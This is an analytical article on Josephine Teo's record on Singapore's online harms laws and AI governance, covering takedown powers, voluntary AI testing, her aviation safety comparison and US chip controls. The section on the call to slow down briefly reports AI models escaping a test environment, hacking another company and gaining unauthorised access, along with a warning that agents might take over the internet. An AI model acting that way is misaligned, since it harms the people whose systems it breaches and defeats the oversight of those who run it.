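| Online Criminal Harms Act, July 2023 | The police and other designated officers | Online services, other organisations and individuals | Prosecution; a fine of up to S$1 million for services that ignore orders to prevent scams |
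| Ban on deepfakes of election candidates, October 2024 | The Returning Officer, who runs the election | People who post, social media services and internet providers | Fine of up to S$1 million for a service; up to S$1,000, 12 months in prison or both for others |
| Online Safety (Relief and Accountability) Act, November 2025 | The Commissioner of Online Safety | People who post, group administrators and platforms, then internet providers and app stores | Prosecution |

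The 2022 amendments cover what the government calls egregious content, such as material that promotes suicide, terrorism or child sexual abuse. IMDA can order a service to block it for users in Singapore. The largest services must also follow a code of practice that requires systems for limiting harmful content and handling complaints. A service that objects to an order can appeal to Teo, as the minister.

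Under the Online Criminal Harms Act, officers can act if they reasonably suspect that online activity furthers a listed crime, such as drug dealing or incitement to violence. The threshold is lower for scams. The Singapore Police Force's *Introduction to OCHA* justifies this by the speed and scale of the harm. Police can act against an account that appears to be preparing a scam before there are any victims. Recipients of orders under the Act can appeal to a tribunal headed by a judge.

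The election law is much narrower. It bans online election advertising that uses digital manipulation to show a candidate saying or doing something they did not, if it is realistic enough for some people to believe. The ban covers flattering fakes as well as hostile ones and runs from the calling of the election until polls close. It first applied in the 2025 general election. That campaign lasted nine days, so an appeal against a wrong order would probably have come too late to matter. The authorities' best-known takedown order of the campaign, against Facebook posts by foreigners, relied on a separate ban on foreign election advertising.

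The 2025 Act lets victims of intimate image abuse, image-based child abuse or doxxing (publishing someone's identity details to harm them) complain directly to the commission. Victims of harassment or stalking must first complain to the platform and wait 24 hours. The commissioner needs only a reason to suspect harm before telling the poster, the group's administrator or the platform to act. If a platform refuses, the commissioner can have internet providers block its site or app stores remove its app.

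Victims can also sue. In proven cases of intimate image abuse or image-based child abuse, courts must award at least S$5,000 for each image. A platform's liability is capped at S$500,000 per case (Lee and Koh, 2026, *New Online Safety Commission opens its doors to help victims*). Twelve large services have deadlines for answering a victim's formal notice. According to the Ministry of Law's *Online Safety Commission Launch Annex*, they have six hours for the most explicit images, 24 hours for other image abuse and 48 hours for everything else.

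### Fast removal and executive power

Teo argues that these powers are needed because victims wait too long for help. In March 2025 she told Parliament that platforms usually failed to remove harmful content when victims reported it. Singapore Law Watch's *new online harms support centre to operate from 2026* records that she cited an IMDA study in which Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube took at least five days on average to respond. One of her examples was an 18-year-old whose face someone had put on another person's naked body in a video. A court order that takes weeks is of little use to that victim, because others can copy the video within hours.

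The problem also seemed to be growing. In the ministry's April 2024 poll of 2,098 people, 74% had come across harmful content online, up from 65% a year earlier, according to Malay Mail (2024). By then, the 2022 amendments had been in force for over a year. The poll counted much milder material than the amendments cover, so the rise doesn't prove that they failed, but it helps explain why the government also wanted a remedy for individuals.

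Opposition MPs and civil-liberties groups object to officials deciding what people may publish. The Workers' Party made this argument in 2019, before Teo led the ministry, when it voted against a law that lets ministers order corrections to statements they judge false. The party wanted the courts to decide instead. Human Rights Watch and other groups warned that a government could use such powers against its critics. Later laws leave most decisions to officials instead of ministers, but those officials still work for the government.

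This objection is weakest for the harms that the commission handles now. It is usually easy to establish whether someone has posted a naked picture of another person without consent, and few people would defend the post as political speech. But the Act covers eight more harms, including false material, incitement of enmity and statements harmful to reputation, which the government will bring into force in stages. These are far harder to judge, and they are common accusations in politics. The government has narrowed the harm to reputation. Rahayu Mahzam, in *Second Reading Opening Speech By MOS Rahayu Mahzam*, told Parliament that a statement must also be likely to cause the victim some further harm.

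The commission can require six prescribed services, including Facebook, YouTube and X, to block a whole class of material, including future posts. It can also tell them to reduce engagement with such material, or to collect identifying information about a user that they do not already hold. A campaign of abuse may justify each of these powers, but a mistaken block would silence many people at once, and the power to collect information could discourage anonymous criticism.

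Under the Act's safeguards, a person whose post the commission has blocked can ask it to reconsider within 14 days, and can then appeal to an independent panel for S$200. According to the Ministry of Law's *The Online Safety Commission Begins Operations on 29 June 2026* (2026), the panel's six members include two law deans and a psychiatrist. But Teo, as minister, appoints them for three-year terms, and they review an order only after the commission has issued it. Requiring a judge to confirm orders about reputation or falsehood within a few days would preserve most of the speed and address much of the critics' concern.

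Defenders also respond to the free speech objection by arguing that abuse silences people. SG Her Empowerment, a charity that supports victims, surveyed 1,048 residents in April 2026 and found that nearly four in ten had experienced online harm. Its chairperson said people increasingly censored themselves for fear of becoming targets, according to Koh (2026), in *Young victims of doxing among 200 cases*. The charity is a partner of the commission and so has an interest in its success, but the point is fair, and the choice is partly about whose speech to protect.

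### How often officials have used the powers

The commission received about 200 reports in its first month and more than 500 in its first two, mostly about doxxing and harassment. In one early case, a pornographic website removed an intimate recording after the commission ordered it to. In another, a platform took down the phone numbers and photographs of two children and suspended the accounts responsible. Sardar (2026) wrote in *Online Safety Commission received over 500 reports in first two months* that platforms had resolved more than 90% of the reports referred to them. These figures do not show how many formal orders the commission gave, or how many it got wrong.

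The Online Criminal Harms Act has a longer record. In February 2026, the head of the office that administers the Act told reporters that scams made up more than nine in ten of the items that services had removed under it (Chua, 2026, *Criminal cybercontent*). The police also said that services had obeyed every direction, generally within 24 hours. So far, officials have used the Act mainly against scams, the use its critics find easiest to accept.

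There is some evidence that the Act works. Scam cases involving the services designated under it, such as Meta's platforms, Telegram and the online marketplace Carousell, fell by 36.5% in 2025, from 31,184 to 19,787. All other scam cases fell by only about 14%, from 20,317 to 17,521. Banks and telecoms companies also tightened their defences in the same period, so the Act does not explain the whole decline, but the larger fall on the designated services suggests that it helped. Victims still lost more than S$913 million in 2025, down from S$1.1 billion in 2024.

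In September 2025 the police ordered Meta to act against Facebook scams that impersonated senior politicians. Those scams declined, but scammers began impersonating people the order did not cover, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Issuance of Implementation Directive to Meta Under the Online Criminal Harms Act* (2026). A second order in January 2026 covered more people and required stronger facial recognition. By August the government had issued stricter codes of practice and proposed raising the maximum penalty for breaking them to S$10 million, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Mid Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026). Teo had left Home Affairs before either order was issued, so most of the credit or blame for them belongs to her former colleagues there.

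## Her policy and public views on artificial intelligence

Singapore has no general law on artificial intelligence (AI). It has laws against particular harms, such as election deepfakes, but Teo's ministry otherwise relies mostly on voluntary guides and tests for companies. In 2026 Teo began to speak more openly about making some safeguards compulsory, but she gave no timetable.

### The strategy, the tests and the guides

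The National AI Strategy sets the government's priorities for AI, including the supply of skilled workers, computing power and data. Lawrence Wong, then deputy prime minister, launched the current version in December 2023. The strategy covers the government's own work and spending, so it puts no duties on companies. Teo's ministry is now updating it. In *Opening Address by Minister Josephine Teo at ATxSummit 2026* (2026), Teo described the update as a "double-click" and not a reboot. One new programme is meant to help 10,000 small and medium-sized companies use AI.

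Wong, now prime minister, leads the wider effort as chair of the National AI Council. The government set up the council in early 2026 to bring AI into four sectors that together make up more than 40% of the economy: transport and trade links, advanced manufacturing, healthcare and finance. Teo's ministry supports the council, and other ministers lead work in their own fields.

AI Verify is more directly her ministry's work. IMDA launched it in 2022, a year after she took office. A company uses the software to test whether its AI system gives fair and reliable results, and completes a checklist about how it manages the system. Using it is voluntary, there is no pass mark, and the company decides whether to publish the results. In 2025 IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit that develops the toolkit with industry, ran the Global AI Assurance Pilot, a voluntary trial of testing by outside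 specialists.

Singapore's AI Safety Institute, which the government established at a university in 2024, tests models and researches their risks, but cannot stop a company from releasing one. The Singapore Consensus of 2025 is a non-binding list of research priorities for making AI safe. Scientists from several countries, including the United States and China, wrote it at a meeting in Singapore hosted by Teo's ministry, and a group including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell updated it in May 2026.

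In January 2026, Teo's ministry launched the newest guide, which covers AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, such as sending emails or changing files. It advises companies to limit what an agent can reach, make named people accountable for it, test and monitor it, and teach staff how to use it. An update in May added examples from companies such as PwC and Workday. Companies can ignore the advice without penalty, but laws such as those on data protection still apply to what their agents do.

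### Public good, jobs and the "trusted node"

Teo sums up her aim as "AI for the public good, for Singapore and the world". In *Transcript of Minister Josephine Teo's Fireside Chat at Fortune Brainstorm AI*, Teo (2025) argued that the market will produce plenty of commercial uses by itself, so the government should also push for AI in hospitals, public transport and policing. She includes the world because she hopes other countries can adopt what works in Singapore, as she explained at the United Nations in September 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Public good is Singapore's 'North Star' for its AI vision* (2026).

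The government has at least followed this advice itself. Almost 70% of public officers regularly use AI, and agencies use it to spot unusual cargo and detect scams, according to Lee (2026) in *AI innovation should be measured by impact on people*. Teo's test in that speech, though, was whether the technology improves people's lives, which the 70% figure does not measure.

Teo wants both wide adoption of AI and safeguards on it, because she thinks people will abandon a technology they do not trust. "Trust allows innovation to scale," she said. This reasoning is plausible for products that people can refuse, but less convincing when they have no choice, such as when an employer or a government office uses AI to make decisions about them.

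On jobs, Teo says AI should "work in support of humans" (Chakraborty, 2026). At a fireside chat on AI, she called it unrealistic to expect AI regulation to prevent inequality, and preferred help for people changing jobs and access to housing, healthcare and education (Teo, 2026). The state would bear much of the cost, as in her wage policy. She is right that a safety rule for AI models is a poor tool for sharing income. But the success of her approach depends on how generous the help is, and Singapore's main payment for people who lose their jobs, which began in 2025, is capped at S$6,000 over six months.

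In the same discussion she called Singapore a "trusted node", meaning that foreign companies and governments can let their most advanced technology into the country because nobody there will misuse it. To keep that trust, she said, Singapore must act consistently and on principle, and choose technology according to its own interests, even when its choices please one power more than another.

### The comparison with aviation

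On 17 September 2026, Teo wrote on LinkedIn that AI may eventually need a safety system like civil aviation's. Lee (2026) set out the comparison in *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust*. Passengers arrive safely because thousands of standards and regulations govern how companies build and service aircraft and how authorities manage airspace and airports. Airlines must also train their staff and apply the safeguards every time. Teo argued that without these measures, neither passengers nor crew would board, and the industry would never have grown.

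She had used an earlier version of this comparison with aviation in February to explain why a country with no leading AI developer should care about AI safety. In *Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at AI Safety at the Global Level*, Teo (2026) pointed out that Singapore does not make aircraft either, but it runs a major airport and so has to care how others make them. In November she added the international bodies that set standards to the comparison. By then, Wong had proposed that countries share reports of AI failures and near misses, as they do for aircraft.

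The table pairs each part of aviation with the nearest AI arrangement that Singapore has or has proposed. Teo herself did not match each part to an AI safeguard.

| Part of aviation safety | Nearest arrangement for AI | Compulsory? |
|---|---|---|
| Standards for building aircraft | The AI Safety Institute's tests of models | No |
| Servicing and repair | Repeated testing with tools such as AI Verify | No |
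| Management of airspace and airports | The CSA's rules for critical computer systems | Yes, but for cybersecurity only |
| Staff training and consistent safeguards | The guides for companies, including the one on agents | No |
| International standards | Work with two standards bodies, ISO and IEC, on testing generative AI | No |
| Reports of accidents and near misses | Wong's proposed pilot | No |

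The right-hand column shows how far Singapore's AI rules are from the aviation system Teo admires. Aviation safety depends on binding rules. An airline needs official permission to fly from Changi, and the regulator can ground its planes. Her comparison supports binding rules for AI better than it supports Singapore's current voluntary ones, and she accepted that AI would need "similar set-ups" in time.

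The comparison with aviation is a weaker guide to what the rules for AI should contain. Engineers have had a century to learn why aircraft crash, whereas Teo says the safeguards for advanced AI "are still taking shape". Singapore's aviation regulator can also rely on the American and European authorities that approve Boeing and Airbus designs. No foreign authority yet approves AI models in a way that other countries accept, so Singapore would have to assess the models itself or help create such an authority.

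### Binding rules, voluntary standards and labels

Teo favours both binding rules and voluntary standards. In February 2026 she said that turning safety research into practical guardrails would "very often" mean imposed standards, regulations and laws. She gave the example of the 2025 online safety law, which she presented as a remedy for harmful AI-generated images. She also warned that poorly targeted rules could slow innovation while leading people to believe, wrongly, that the state had protected them. In her view, governments should therefore decide where to make requirements mandatory and where to let industries organise themselves, perhaps with insurance as an incentive.

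In July 2025 she had put more weight on regulatory restraint, telling the Fortune conference that governments should not "overly restrict" AI's growth. She described a gradual approach in which governments set out principles, then work with industry to define and reduce the risks, but added that Singapore would move quickly once it was ready. The main change since then is that she talks more openly about compulsory rules. Singapore already had binding laws on AI-made content in 2025, and its tests for AI systems were still voluntary in 2026.

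In her February remarks, Teo compared AI to a sofa from IKEA. The shop has tested the sofa by having it jumped on perhaps 25,000 times, so parents don't have to, and she thought it equally unreasonable to expect ordinary users to test AI. Her comparison supports compulsory testing more strongly than she argued, because buyers who can't test a product usually can't tell which sellers have skipped the test either.

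Teo has proposed labels for AI applications to address part of this problem. She raised the idea in May 2026 and explained it the next month in *Panel Discussion Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at Asia Economic Summit* (Teo, 2026). Like the labels on bread or medicine, these would show users what an application is for and what they should not use it for. Her ministry was asking developers what they could disclose without giving away trade secrets. The scheme would probably start as voluntary, and the government would then judge whether it worked.

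Singapore introduced a voluntary cybersecurity label for smart devices in 2020 and made its basic level compulsory for home Wi-Fi routers the following year. AI labels will be harder to write because a chatbot, unlike a router, does different things for different users. A label about intended use also does not show how often the product fails.

### Whether voluntary testing is enough

The European Union has taken the opposite approach with its AI Act. It bans a few uses, places duties on the makers of the most general models, and will require providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to manage risks, keep records and allow human oversight. Fines for banned uses can reach 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. The argument for such a law is that voluntary tests attract the companies that need them least. Careless companies can skip the tests or hide bad results,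 while careful companies bear costs that their competitors avoid.

The assurance pilot is the closest thing to a trial of Singapore's method. It paired 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The participants found that general benchmarks were little help in assessing the risks of a particular use, and that suitable test data rarely existed, so they often had to make their own. They also learned to check the steps inside an application as well as its final answers, and to have people review the results when one AI model graded another.

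These lessons help anyone who wants to test AI well, and they support Teo's view that a government should learn how to test before it makes testing compulsory. But the participants were volunteers, and nobody compared them with similar organisations that did no testing, so the pilot can't show that voluntary testing changes what a reluctant company does, which is her critics' main concern.

Wong has strengthened the critics' case. In October 2026 he said that information about the safety of the most advanced ("frontier") models comes from the companies that develop them, according to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026). He also said that users encounter serious failures and near misses that existing reporting rules may not cover. In September he was one of 22 signatories of *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*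 (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which supports mandatory testing before release, independent evaluation and a possible international institution, a stricter standard than Singapore applies domestically.

A defender of Teo would reply that Singapore cannot enforce such a standard alone, because a developer could withdraw a model from a market of six million people more cheaply than it could redesign it. The European Union, with about 450 million people, has far more leverage. This argument is strong for frontier models, but Meta and other large foreign platforms have obeyed Singapore's orders on scams and online harm. The state also has full authority over the hospitals, banks and employers that use AI in Singapore, and could require them to test high-risk systems without requiring anything of developers in California.

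For the models themselves, the government has looked to other countries for help. Vivian Balakrishnan, the foreign minister, raised the idea of a United Nations convention on AI safeguards in September. Teo wants a more modest "coalition of the willing" to start with practical matters such as incident reports, and cited Singapore's recent talks with Norway and Finland. Both countries signed a declaration in Paris on 9 November covering incident reporting and independent evaluation, but Singapore is not among the nine governments listed in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

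### The call to slow down

Teo's aviation post came five days after Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, urged developers to slow the growth of their models' capabilities. He warned that within six to twelve months AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI supported a slowdown. They had recent reasons to worry. In July, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked another company, and Meta and Anthropic later reported unauthorised access by their models.

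Teo did not join the call. She wrote that safeguards "must keep pace" with AI, but also that they need more research and testing, which "takes time". Supporters of a slowdown can accept both statements and argue that if capabilities are growing faster than safeguards, and safeguards can't be hurried, the remaining way to close the gap is to slow capabilities.

Balakrishnan gave the government's clearest answer. Garekar (2026), in *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*, reports that he thought it was too late for a halt because of great-power rivalry and the money at stake. Singapore also has no frontier developer of its own to slow down. But his argument is stronger against a complete halt than against Amodei's proposal, since some of the companies with the most money at stake were asking for a slower pace. Singapore could have backed them without giving up much, though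 its backing alone would have changed little.

### Who should control the technology

Many governments want "sovereign AI", meaning AI that their own country builds, owns or controls. Teo argued against the strict version of this in June 2026. Very few countries can build and maintain everything that AI requires, from chips to applications. She had said in February that trying to keep it all at home gives "a false sense of security" and cuts a country off from better technology. Her alternative is to use AI in public services, learn from that how to govern it, and keep enough suppliers to be able to switch. In her view, buyers should compare performance, price, security and resilience, and care less about a product's country of origin.

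The case for national control is that a supplier's government can cut off access for reasons unrelated to the customer. Having several suppliers is little protection if they all depend on chips from one country. A state that owns its computers and models can at least keep essential services running during a dispute.

Singapore has hedged a little by funding SEA-LION, a family of open models trained on Southeast Asian languages. But recent versions build on models from Google and Alibaba, and training them takes advanced chips that Singapore does not make. This supports Teo's claim that full independence is out of reach, but it also means her strategy depends on other governments' goodwill. The United States tested that strategy five months after she made the argument.

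### Between the United States and China

Teo has tried to keep Singapore open to both the United States and China. In 2025 she described separate government dialogues with each. She said Singapore had compared methods of assessing AI risk with the Americans and hoped to learn about AI in industry from the Chinese. In September 2026 she said that relying on a single country's technology "is not sustainable and does not build resilience".

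That month, Teo answered a question in Parliament about two rival groupings. China had invited Singapore to join its proposed World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, and the United States leads Pax Silica, a coalition to secure the supply of chips and other things AI needs. CNA's *Josephine Teo on Singapore’s position on global AI cooperation initiatives* (2026) records that the Association of Southeast Asian Nations had no common position on either, and that Singapore would weigh the Chinese invitation alongside its wider dealings with China. But Singapore had already signed Pax Silica's founding declaration in December 2025.

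On 16 November 2026 the US government announced that companies would need licences to send advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. It wanted to stop China from obtaining the chips through other countries or using them remotely in foreign data centres. Companies with US headquarters or a US parent company are exempt if they meet reporting requirements, according to Xinhua's *Singapore studies impact of new U.S. chip export controls* (2026).

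The rule followed weeks of attention to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company accused of buying Nvidia chips and sending them on to China. Singapore and the United States are both investigating the company. Singapore's home affairs ministry said American agencies had done little to help its investigations, as Ng (2026) reported in *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*.

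In San Francisco on 17 November, Teo responded to the new AI chip controls by saying that Singapore would not condone companies that used the country to break foreign laws, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore engaging US, businesses after new AI chip controls* (2026). She promised to seek "trusted access" for legitimate businesses and asked people to judge the whole relationship with the United States. As evidence of confidence in Singapore, she pointed to the AI companies expanding there. OpenAI had opened a laboratory in May, and Anthropic had opened an office and agreed in October to hold technical exchanges with Singapore's safety institutions.

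The same day, she met Jeffrey Kessler, the US under secretary of commerce, and they agreed to work out practical arrangements for continued access, according to CNA's *Arrangements in place to continue access to advanced US chips amid cutback* (2026). Tham (2026) reported in *S'pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use* that Wong went further and offered to help the United States check how companies in Singapore use the chips.

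The rule was a setback for Teo's "trusted node" approach, since the US government had decided that Singapore's own controls were not enough. The quick meeting with Kessler suggests that the approach still had some value, because Singapore could offer cooperation in return for access. That cooperation makes Singapore less neutral, and Chinese companies may hesitate to use data centres that American officials can check. Until the two governments settle the arrangements, Singaporean companies need licences that their American competitors in Singapore can avoid.
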